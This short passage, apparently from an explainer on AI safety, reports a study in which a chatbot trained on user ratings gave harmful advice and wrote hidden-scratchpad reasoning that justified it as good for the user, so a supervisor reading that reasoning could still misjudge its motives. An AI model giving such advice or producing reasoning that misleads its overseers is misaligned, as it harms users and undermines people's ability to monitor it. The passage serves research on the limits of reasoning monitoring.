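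Written reasoning can mislead even without such pressure. Williams and colleagues asked a chatbot trained on user ratings to reason in a hidden scratchpad, which it had not used in training. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A supervisor who read all of it could still misunderstand why the chatbot gave that advice.
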